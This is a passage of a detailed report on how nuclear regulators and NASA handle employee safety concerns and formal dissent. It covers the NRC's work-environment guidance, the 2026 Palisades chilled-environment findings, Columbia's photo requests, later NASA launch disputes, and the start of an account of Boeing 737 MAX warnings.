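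After Davis-Besse, the NRC told its inspectors to look harder for faults that plant staff had come to tolerate. In 2003 it strengthened their routine reviews and added regular checks on longstanding problems and on whether staff were learning from events elsewhere. The current procedure suggests looking for repeated work orders, defective equipment that staff have accepted "as is" and limits that engineers have revised. NASA and Thiokol had similarly accepted more and more O-ring erosion before the Challenger launch. The procedure also has inspectors trace some problems, such as boric acid buildup, back at least five years.

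### The 2005 guidance

In August 1999 the NRC received a petition about training managers to maintain a workplace where employees feel free to speak, and it denied the petition in April 2004. By then the commissioners had asked NRC staff to write guidance on good practice instead, which the agency issued in August 2005.

The NRC wrote that companies are "expected, although not required by regulation" to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, taking the same approach as it had in its 1996 policy. It also said that inspectors would not use the new guidance to expand their existing assessments of plants. Fifteen license holders, one organization and two individuals commented on the draft. The agency acknowledged that it was still finding weaknesses at every type of facility it regulated.

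Much of the NRC's advice concerns everyday practices rather than dedicated offices. Companies can let staff write up concerns during working hours. They can also interview departing employees, who may mention problems they had kept quiet about, and thank employees who raise concerns, though some would rather not have the attention. The NRC also suggests that senior managers review proposed dismissals and demotions in advance. Two warning signs of retaliation are a supervisor in an unusual hurry and a punishment that does not fit the employee's earlier appraisals.

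The guidance describes what an ECP should achieve but leaves the procedure to each company.

### One concern, step by step

Suppose a warehouse inspector checks a delivery of bolts for an emergency cooling pump and finds that the markings on some of them do not match the supplier's certificates. Her supervisor tells her to accept them anyway because the pump is due back in service that night. She could write a condition report, but her supervisor would know who wrote it, so she goes to the ECP instead. This case is invented, but its details follow the NRC's guidance.

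**Intake.** The program may accept visits, phone calls and notes left in a drop box. The NRC advises companies to put the office somewhere easy to reach but not so visible that colleagues notice who goes in. An investigator writes down what the inspector saw and checks the wording with her.

**Confidentiality.** She asks him to keep her name from her managers. He agrees, but he cannot guarantee that nobody will guess it, because only three people handled the delivery. The NRC recommends protecting identities only "to the extent appropriate".

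The pump goes back into service that night, so the investigator cannot wait until he finishes his inquiry to report the hazard. He passes the facts to the control room without giving her name, and operators decide whether they can rely on the pump. Other staff decide whether the plant has to notify the NRC. Concerns raised through the ECP should get the same safety checks as any condition report.

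**Investigation.** The investigator reports to a senior executive, so neither her supervisor nor the supervisor's boss controls the inquiry. Engineers test the bolts and check other deliveries from the same supplier. They find that the steel is right but the supplier mixed up the certificates. The investigator also asks why the supervisor accepted parts without valid papers. The investigator is independent of her department but not of the company, which pays him and can change his budget.

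**Feedback.** He tells her what the engineers found and what the plant will do about the supplier. For privacy reasons, he may not be able to tell her whether the company disciplined her supervisor.

**Appeal.** She thinks the engineers tested too few bolts. The NRC suggests taking such a disagreement further through either a formal review of a differing professional opinion or dispute resolution such as mediation.

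She can also go to the NRC at any time, even before she tells the company. ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*, which reprints the NRC's answers to common questions, explains that workers can approach any NRC employee or call a hotline. An employee who doubts that the ECP will keep her name secret has good reason to go to the NRC first.

### How inspectors check

Resident inspectors are NRC employees who work at the plant full time. They routinely review new condition reports and compare the problems staff have recorded with those they find themselves. If inspectors keep finding faults that nobody wrote up, staff may be missing them or choosing not to report them. Twice a year, inspectors look for patterns across the plant's records. According to the NRC, a department that reports very few problems of its own can also be a warning sign.

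Records say little about people who have kept quiet, so inspectors also interview staff. The procedure tells them to choose mostly people who are not supervisors, from several departments and with different levels of experience. They also interview contractors who have been on site for at least six months. Suggested questions include:

- Is it worth taking the time to report a problem?
- Do you hear back when you do?
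- Are you confident that the ECP will keep your name confidential?
- How do managers react when a safety concern delays the schedule?

The first two questions are about whether speaking up seems futile. The NRC also recognizes that overworked staff may avoid reporting a fault because they would have to deal with it themselves.

An employee who is afraid to tell a manager about a problem may also be afraid to tell an inspector in an interview, so inspectors also look at the company's own surveys, the ECP's files and the number of allegations the NRC receives. To protect people who used the ECP, inspectors discuss its cases only with plant staff who already have access to the files.

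If inspectors suspect that workers at a plant are reluctant to raise safety concerns, the NRC can send a team to investigate under a separate procedure. That procedure, *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2011), covered only whether workers feel free to speak. NRC staff later recommended widening it to cover a plant's entire safety culture, so that the agency could press a company to act before its safety rating fell.

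### Letters and fines

When a team confirms the problem, the NRC can send the company a chilling effect letter, in which it describes what inspectors found and asks for a response. The letter is public and puts the company under pressure from its workforce and neighbors as well as the regulator, but it is not a penalty. The NRC can fine a company for retaliating against someone, but not for having a workforce that is afraid to raise concerns.

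This limit was already clear at Palisades in 2014, when another company, Entergy, owned the plant. Michigan Public (2014) reported that 29 security officers had told the NRC they were not comfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation from supervisors. An NRC spokeswoman said the agency took this seriously but could not take enforcement action because it was not a violation. That June, former workers accused managers of lying to regulators about their efforts to fix the problem, according to Michigan Public's *Former Palisades workers claim retaliation for raising concerns* (2014).

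One former security officer alleged retaliation against her personally, which would have been a violation. Smith (2015) reported that the NRC investigated and found no discrimination. That finding is compatible with a chilled work environment, since employees can be reluctant to raise concerns even when no retaliation has been proven.

The chilled-environment case at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where workers had raised thousands of concerns in 1985, did lead to a proposed fine. In March 2016 the NRC wrote to TVA, which owns Watts Bar, about pressure on control-room operators in the plant's operations department during a reactor startup the previous November. In 2020, about five years after the startup, the NRC proposed fining TVA for violations connected with it and for inaccurate information the agency had received about it.

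### Palisades in 2026

Palisades shut down in 2022, and its new owner, Holtec International, set out to make it the first US reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning. The NRC put the plant back under its normal reactor oversight system on August 25, 2025, according to the inspection report *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Nguyen, 2026).

On two days in February 2026, sensors at the Palisades nuclear plant detected raised levels of airborne radiation in a work area. Workers took some precautions but did not alert the radiation protection manager, as the rules required. They also failed to write condition reports when radiation reached the level at which work should stop, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). The NRC rated the main finding green, its lowest level of significance, and linked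 it to weaknesses in how the plant identifies and resolves problems. Nothing in the finding suggests that the workers were afraid to report the problems, and they may have misunderstood the rules or been in a hurry.

On July 20 the NRC began a separate inspection of whether staff felt free to speak. It acted on information from its routine inspections and from "other avenues" that it did not name. The three inspectors, who included the manager of the agency's safety culture program, finished on September 3.

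The NRC's October 13 letter to Holtec, *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), reported that most staff felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns and that inspectors found no violations. But the supply chain and quality assurance departments had a chilled work environment. Employees there hesitated to use all the available routes for raising concerns because they feared retaliation.

Supply chain staff buy and receive parts, and quality assurance staff check other people's work. The NRC's 1996 policy also named the quality assurance group as a place employees could take concerns if they did not want to go to their supervisor. If the people in that group are themselves afraid, the plant has a weaker check on its work and employees have one fewer place to take a concern.

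The letter said that information in the corrective action program, the ECP and other sources had given Holtec's managers opportunities to identify problems with the safety culture. They had taken some action, but it had not worked in the two departments. The ECP had therefore collected useful evidence without fixing the problems. An ECP can investigate one supervisor's behavior, but changing how a department is run takes a decision by senior managers.

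The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to hire an independent organization with experience of such assessments to evaluate the plant. Before the evaluation starts, Holtec has to send a plan covering:

- what it will do immediately to show that work remains acceptable
- how the evaluators will be independent of the departments involved
- how it will look for the same problem elsewhere on site
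- how it will judge whether its corrective actions work
- how it will address the effectiveness of the corrective action program and the ECP.

The NRC asked for the plan within 30 days, or by November 12, and for a meeting about two weeks after receiving it. At Millstone in 1996, by contrast, the agency ordered outside oversight and made it a condition of restarting.

### Why the restart went ahead

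The NRC said it remained confident that the problem would not adversely affect the restart, because people at the plant independently verify work, supervisors oversee it, and departments consult each other. Inspectors also found that staff throughout the plant followed procedures and understood that they should stop and ask questions when unsure.

The distinction from Millstone is reasonable but limited. Millstone had problems across the site, a long record of retaliation and three reactors with unresolved safety faults, while the inspectors described an isolated problem at Palisades. But the reassurance depends partly on people checking one another's work, and quality assurance is one of the groups that does this. The NRC also asked Holtec to find out whether workers outside the two departments were reluctant to raise concerns, so it had not yet determined how isolated the problem was.

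Other problems made the decision look worse to critics. Holtec had begun loading fuel at the end of August, before the inspectors finished. On September 21 it announced a halt because a fuel assembly had tilted after workers placed it in the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). On October 14, the day after it sent the letter, the NRC approved a plan to retrieve the assembly.

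NEIS's *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems at Controversial Nuclear Plant* (2026), a press release from an Illinois campaign group, said that nine of 15 candidates had failed their reactor operator exam. The group also objected that Holtec had never run a nuclear plant and that the NRC had ignored independent engineers' warnings about removing the fuel. These complaints are relevant to whether Holtec is ready to run a reactor, but they are not evidence that its staff are afraid to speak up.

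Workers had recovered the assembly by October 22. That day, *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (Combs, 2026) reported that opposition to the restart was growing. By November 30, Holtec had finished loading fuel and put the lid back on the reactor.

### Twelve allegations

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from each site's current and former employees and contractors, and anonymous allegations. In the first nine months of 2026, Palisades had the most of any reactor site. No other site had more than seven, and the average was below three.

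| Site | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Watts Bar | 7 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Saint Lucie, Florida | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Vogtle's new reactors, Georgia | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The rise at Palisades could reflect distrust of Holtec, since employees who expect their managers to ignore or punish them may go to the regulator instead. It could also reflect trust in the NRC, since employees are unlikely to take a concern to an agency they think will ignore it or leak their name. The same employee may distrust Holtec and trust the NRC.

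A third possibility is that there was more to report. A closed plant has fewer workers than one preparing to restart, and restart work involves repairs, new parts and tight schedules. The figures for Vogtle fit this explanation. There were 29 allegations about its new reactors in 2022, when workers were still finishing construction, and two in 2026, when the reactors were running.

The number of concerns raised inside the company would help distinguish between these explanations. If reports to the Palisades ECP had also risen sharply since 2024, that would suggest a larger workforce willing to speak up both inside the company and to the NRC, as NRC staff concluded about Millstone in 1998. Employees would seem to be avoiding the company if ECP reports had fallen while allegations rose. The NRC recommends this comparison, but its public table includes only the allegations.

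The October letter makes distrust a more likely explanation for at least some of the allegations, but it does not say how many came from the two chilled departments. With numbers this small, a single dispute involving several people could also account for much of an increase. Saint Lucie went from four allegations to 21 and back to three within two years.

The NRC's inspection procedure treats high allegation counts at a site as a reason to look closer. Warning signs include a sudden rise to at least double the industry average and a total more than three times the average for at least two years in a row. Low counts get less attention, although workers who trust neither their employer nor the NRC would also make few allegations.

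### Fewer inspection hours

The commissioners approved a large cut in the team inspection of how plants handle problems, and it took effect on May 1, 2026. On September 1 the NRC reduced the hours to fit an inspection lasting one week. Comparing the new procedure with the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023) shows the difference:

| | 2023 version | September 2026 version |
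|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every two years, about 250 hours | Every three years, 64 to 81 hours |
| Individual problems followed up each year | At least four, about 71 hours at a site with one reactor | At least seven, 90 to 110 hours |
| Specialists suggested for the team | Include safety culture assessors | Safety culture assessors not listed |
| Documents to consider requesting | Include procedures for safety culture and employee concerns | Neither listed |

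At a site with one reactor, the first two rows total about 196 hours a year under the old version and 124 under the new one, a cut of more than a third. The NRC had regularly used the team inspection to sample whether staff felt free to speak. Confirming that they do is still one of the procedure's aims, and it still includes the interview questions. But inspectors now "may" evaluate this as one of the problems they follow up each year, so they can choose other subjects instead.

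There are reasonable arguments for the change. Following up on more individual problems spreads inspectors' attention over the year instead of concentrating it in one visit. It also keeps them checking whether the plant made the repair, which is where Davis-Besse failed. Resident inspectors still read condition reports, workers can still call the NRC, and the agency can send a special team whenever it suspects that workers are afraid to raise concerns. It sent one to Palisades less than three months after the cut took effect.

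But the NRC needs a reason to start a special inspection. Employees who are afraid write fewer condition reports and may avoid the ECP, so a chilled department can look trouble-free on paper. Routine interviews reach people who have not complained to anyone, but inspectors can now skip them. Palisades was also unusual in having a closely watched restart, a rising number of allegations and relevant information in its own files. The NRC might not think to ask about a chilled department at a plant without those advantages.

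## 2003 to 2026: Columbia and NASA's formal dissent process

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for military photographs of the damage, but NASA managers called off the effort to get them. On February 1, hot air entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

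A nuclear plant's employee concerns program can spend weeks investigating a concern, but Columbia's engineers had 15 days between noticing that foam had struck the shuttle and the planned landing. After the accident, NASA made its engineering and safety staff more independent of the projects they check. It also wrote a procedure that lets an engineer take a disagreement as far as the head of the agency.

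### Three requests for photographs

On January 17, engineers noticed the debris strike on launch film. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and the engineers had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its climb. NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance, a shuttle contractor, formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage.

The team used a Boeing computer model called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Team members discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage. But the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris Boeing had used to calibrate the model. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it this time, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. Everyone on the team wanted photographs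 of the wing.

Three requests reached managers by different routes:

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked |
|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the group that studied launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, in person |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at the Johnson Space Center, by phone |
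| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson, by e-mail |

Requests during a flight normally went through the mission's managers. Those managers had taken little part in the team's work, so Rocha went through his own engineering department. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this made the photographs seem useful to engineers rather than necessary for the mission.

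On the morning of January 22, Hale asked a military representative to start planning to photograph Columbia. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for photographs, and they all said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

Ham later said she had not known that the team wanted photographs. An engineer whom managers considered a tile expert had told them to expect only a repair job after landing. According to notes the board obtained, Ham said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could show. In a teaching case on the accident, NASA (2011) noted that formal procedures for requesting such images had long existed but that people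 had rarely used them. The board judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had found the damage early enough.

The Debris Assessment Team took the cancellation as an answer to its own request. A contractor manager had said that NASA would seek photographs only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators asked team members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. The team could not get photographs without first showing that the damage was dangerous, and it needed the photographs to show that. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar demand for proof on the night before the Challenger launch.

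Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers. The next day someone in mission operations offered to pursue the request through her department. Rocha declined, because he believed the same managers would still have to agree.

By January 26 he had accepted his team's conclusion that the damage did not endanger the landing. The next day a manager asked several engineers whether they agreed, and they all said yes. Most structural engineers at Johnson still wanted photographs, however. The remaining disagreement was about whether to photograph the wing, so a procedure that covered only objections to the final conclusion would have missed it.

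### Why other channels did not help

Members of the Debris Assessment Team told investigators they thought colleagues and managers would ridicule people who raised contrary views about safety. The board also found that staff seldom used the shuttle program's hazard reports and that the program sometimes disregarded safety "time outs", which let employees call a halt.

Two landing gear engineers worried that heat might burst Columbia's tires. They considered simulating a landing with two flat tires but at first ruled it out because nobody in charge of the mission had formally asked for it. They then looked into running the simulations after hours, since astronauts were using the facility for training. One of them sent his most worrying results only to his managers and a few engineers, while the reassuring results went to a wider group. Their concerns never reached the Mission Management Team.

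The engineers could also have used the NASA Safety Reporting System, which NASA set up after the Challenger accident. A report on January 22 could have reached headquarters more than a week before the shuttle was due to land. But the safety office there already knew about the photographs. That day one of its managers, Mike Card, raised the subject with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's top safety official, who said he would defer to the shuttle managers. A confidential report would have protected its author but might not have changed O'Connor's mind.

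Card tried again on January 29 with the head of space flight, William Readdy, after the military offered to help. Readdy agreed to accept photographs only if taking them did not interfere with other work, and the military took none.

### Safety staff who depended on the program

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam but said little. The board attributed this partly to how they were funded. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the people who checked the program depended on it for money.

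One official at Johnson Space Center worked for the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at the same time. This person advised the program on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, which meant giving an independent opinion on their own work. The safety organization also lacked the means to do its own detailed analysis, so its staff could either approve the program's decisions or argue in meetings against people who almost always had more information.

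The board considered safety practices effective on the shop floor, where people prepared the shuttles for flight, but it found NASA weak at judging risks to the shuttle as a whole.

The Rogers Commission in 1986, congressional auditors in 1990 and an independent review team in 2000 had already given NASA similar advice, but NASA had not given its safety staff the recommended independence.

The board cited the Aerospace Corporation as an example of what independence could achieve. This nonprofit checks rockets for the Air Force and faces no schedule or cost pressure of its own. The board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with these checks failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The difference at most suggests that the checks reduced failures, since the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways.

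### Engineers outside the project's control

The board recommended an engineering authority with direct funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, rule on exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to decide what counted as an anomaly would have mattered for Columbia, because engineers first classified the foam strike as outside NASA's experience, but managers came to treat it as similar to earlier strikes. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own money and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff.

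NASA now has three kinds of technical authority, covering engineering, safety and health. The people who hold these roles can challenge a project's decisions and do not report to its manager. In 2018 NASA considered a proposal to narrow the scope of this arrangement, but after receiving comments it kept both the scope and the existing independent funding model, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018).

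In 2003 NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. It brings in specialists from across the agency to test and analyze problems independently of the project concerned. Columbia's engineers had no such help. They assumed that foam could not break the hard panels on the front edge of the wing, and nobody tested the assumption until after the accident.

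### How a formal dissent works

Rocha had no recognized way to go over his managers' heads. NASA created one because some dissenting views had not reached the right decision-makers, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. A formal dissent is a substantial disagreement with a decision that someone judges to be against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher managers to review. The process works as follows:

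1. A team member tries to settle the disagreement with the people responsible for the decision. If that fails, the team member can declare a formal dissent.
2. The technical authority for the subject guides the dissent through the process.
3. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. In urgent cases they can present these orally and do the paperwork afterwards.
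4. Managers at the next level up decide and record their decision in writing.
5. A dissenter who is still not satisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the NASA administrator.

The definition in a presentation by NASA (2023) calls for a "timely" review but does not specify a number of days. The presentation also states that dissent should not lead to retribution or suppression. The agency used "dissenting opinion" for the whole process until 2020 and now uses it only for ordinary, informal disagreement.

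An earlier NASA presentation, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, required dissenters to have a sound rationale, rather than just a preference for another option, and to ask specifically for the process to record and resolve the disagreement.

Rocha could probably have met this test on January 22. He had a technical argument, and he thought refusing the photographs could have grave consequences. A written exchange might also have revealed that Ham had never considered his team's request. But Rocha would still have had to start the process himself, against managers who thought the matter was closed.

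NASA said in its presentation that it had numerous examples of dissents that led to safety improvements. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's 2020 review of dissent channels across the federal government, found few public success stories. Both could be right if agencies do not publicize most of their successes, but that leaves outsiders with little evidence that the channels work.

### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

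In June 2006 NASA spent two days reviewing whether the shuttle Discovery was ready for mission STS-121. Most of the concern was about the ice/frost ramps, pieces of foam that covered 34 brackets on the outside of the fuel tank. Foam that came off a ramp during launch could damage the shuttle, as foam had damaged Columbia.

O'Connor, still NASA's safety chief, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, wanted the agency to redesign the ramps before flying. Both signed the certificate of flight readiness but crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. Scolese wrote that he remained "no go" because NASA could lose the shuttle, but that he did not intend to appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was too damaged to return.

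NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a review panel and a propulsion engineering group from three NASA centers also objected. The propulsion group considered the risk unacceptable and thought a catastrophe "could easily happen in the life of the program". Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system that NASA had formally classified as an "unacceptable risk", according to Spaceflight Now.

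Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. Harwood (2006) reported in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* that Griffin disagreed with the rating of the foam as a "probable/catastrophic" threat. According to SpaceNews, Griffin called the review "one of the most open, yet non-adversarial meetings" since his return to NASA. O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* that they had discussed their position openly and believed the crew could return safely. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely about two weeks later.

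The system worked if its purpose was to put the objection in front of someone who could stop the launch. Three years earlier, O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle managers without examining whether Columbia needed to be photographed. This time he put his position in writing and explained it to the public. Unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch, Griffin heard the objection before he decided.

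But the two men did not get the redesign they wanted before the flight. Their acceptance also depended on a backup plan in which the crew would wait on the station for another shuttle to collect them. Without the station, it would have been much harder for them to vote "no-go" and still accept the launch. Their public support for the decision is limited evidence that they were comfortable with it, since they worked for Griffin and NASA published their statement.

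One safe landing is too little evidence to show who was right about the ramps, because the propulsion group was worried about the risk over all the remaining shuttle flights.

NASA did not write the uniform dissent procedure into its project rules until 2007, so STS-121 tested the independence of the two officials more than the procedure. Even under the later rules, Griffin could have made the same decision, because a formal dissent gives the dissenter a hearing and an answer but no veto. Someone has to accept or reject the remaining risk, and a rule that let any senior engineer stop a launch could make it very hard for NASA to fly. The weakness is that the final appeal goes to the administrator, who is also responsible for keeping the program going.

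### Starliner's first crew

On June 5, 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. The capsule had propulsion problems and lost some of its ability to maneuver. NASA brought it back empty that September and kept the astronauts on the station until another spacecraft could take them home in 2025.

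An investigation team completed its report on Starliner's crewed flight test in November 2025 (Space & Defense, *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*). NASA released the report in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the same category as the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said that Starliner had design and engineering faults but that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership" (Scientific American). The investigation also found critical weaknesses in NASA's oversight model (Wattles, *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*). Boeing responded that the report would reinforce its ongoing efforts to improve the vehicle (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

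These findings suggest that the reforms after Columbia did not permanently fix NASA's decision-making. NASA had technical authorities and a formal dissent process throughout the Starliner program, yet its own administrator found serious failures in how leaders made decisions. But NASA handled the decision to bring the capsule back empty better than the decisions about Columbia's wing. It chose the safer option without requiring anyone to prove that the capsule would fail, even though that option was expensive and embarrassing.

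### The Artemis II heat shield

In 2022 NASA's Orion capsule flew around the Moon without a crew and came back with chunks missing from its heat shield. According to Moon Monday, NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the shield because the material was not porous enough to let it escape. For Artemis II, the first flight with astronauts, NASA kept the same material and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the buildup.

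Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, spent months warning NASA's leaders about this plan. On January 8, 2026, he attended a meeting about it at headquarters. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, his account of the meeting, he wrote that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final and that he, Camarda, was not allowed to present his position.

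Isaacman said he had reviewed the data and discussed it with NASA's engineers, and that he had full confidence in them. He hoped giving Camarda and another former astronaut access to the agency's experts would ease their concerns, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. The blogger, who had strongly opposed flying with a crew, wrote that the report had eased his fears somewhat.

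Howard Hu, who managed NASA's Orion program, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that the shield could still lose some charred material on the new path, but less than before. According to New Space Economy, engineers studied what would happen if large chunks came off by exposing the structure underneath to extreme heat for up to 10 minutes, and concluded that the crew would survive a partial failure.

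Critics objected that NASA had neither changed the heat shield's material nor retested the shield on an uncrewed flight. One expert, Pope, told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of the shield failing between one in five and one in 50. Even at one in five, a safe return was the most likely outcome, so no one could judge from the mission's result alone whether NASA had been right to take the risk.

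Critics who meet the experts only after a decision is final can learn the agency's reasons but cannot change the result. Isaacman could reasonably say that NASA had already studied the question and could not reopen it for every outside critic. Camarda was also outside the formal process, which NASA designed for members of its own teams. A current engineer with the same objection could have demanded a written answer.

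### A letter of dissent in 2025

In July 2025, 287 scientists and current and former NASA employees used the language of that process in an open letter called the Voyager Declaration, writing, "This document constitutes our Formal Dissent" (Stand Up for Science, *The NASA Voyager Declaration*). They objected to budget cuts, cancelled grants and a "culture of organizational silence" that they said could endanger astronauts. They also opposed changes to the technical authorities for any reason other than safety and mission success.

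The signers addressed the letter to Sean Duffy, the acting administrator, because he was the last person to whom a dissent could be escalated. According to *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent* (Chang, 2025), NASA's press secretary replied that the agency would never compromise on safety and would design any staff reductions to protect safety-critical roles.

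Of the signers, 156 withheld their names, and at least 55 of those who gave them were current employees (Wattles, *In scathing letter, NASA workers rebuke 'rapid and wasteful changes' at agency*). The large share of anonymous signatures is consistent with the letter's claim that staff were afraid to speak, but does not prove it, because people may sign anonymously out of caution and the signers do not represent the whole workforce.

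It is debatable whether the letter counted as a formal dissent. NASA's test is whether a change would be "for the good of NASA", and the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) described that test as one to read broadly, which favors the signers. But the process works best when an identifiable engineer disputes a particular decision and a higher official can reverse it. The signers were objecting to changes that, according to FLYING, the White House had dictated, so Duffy could reply but could not overrule the president.

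## 2011 to 2019: warnings inside Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered new software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

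More than two years before the first crash, Boeing employees e-mailed colleagues with questions about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. The FAA did not hear about these questions, even though some of the employees who asked them did certification work on its behalf. At NASA, an engineer could by then take a formal dissent as far as the head of the agency.

Much of what is known about these warnings comes from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's investigators spent 18 months on the case, received about 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, called the report the most scathing account of the failures up to that point. Democratic staff wrote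 the report, so its conclusions about motive are the majority party's. The dated e-mails and test records it quotes are stronger evidence than those conclusions.

### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient competitor to the 737. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing one. The engines did not fit under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some maneuvers their position tended to push the nose too high, which can cause a stall, or loss of lift.

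Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots did not have to do anything.
3. If the pilots corrected the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS could activate again.
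4. To stop it for good, the pilots had to cut the electrical power to the stabilizer with two switches.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, so a single failed sensor could trigger it. An earlier version that Boeing had built for an Air Force tanker had more safeguards. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick.

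MCAS was at first a weak system for unusual conditions at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS operate at lower speeds and raised the maximum stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

The design relied on pilots to respond quickly to a malfunction. Federal guidance assumed they would do so within four seconds, and Boeing's documents gave about four seconds as a typical response time. But Boeing had obtained the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

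On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same faulty sensor set off MCAS, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to use the two switches. The captain reported several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information about the fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times on their flight.

Boeing had a financial reason to present the MAX as little different from the older 737. Southwest Airlines had 200 MAX aircraft on firm order, and Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the new model.

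### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these authorized representatives, who checked designs and tests for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

The FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities around the world do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know the product, and delegating routine checks to them is supposed to leave the FAA free to study designs that are new or critical to safety. Under the older system, each of these engineers dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. A program created in 2005 let Boeing appoint and manage its own representatives and put company managers between them and the FAA's specialists. This spared the specialists many inquiries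 but made it harder for a representative to mention a worry to them.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing that December. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated the final approval to Boeing. It certified the aircraft in March.

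### The warnings by date

| Date | Who raised it | Route and recipient | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | An engineer, reporting that a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | E-mail to two test pilots | Boeing recorded the result in at least six later documents but did not revise its assumption about reaction times |
| February 2013 | An engineer who wanted a synthetic airspeed system | E-mail, then a decision by management | Managers refused because of the cost and the risk of extra pilot training |
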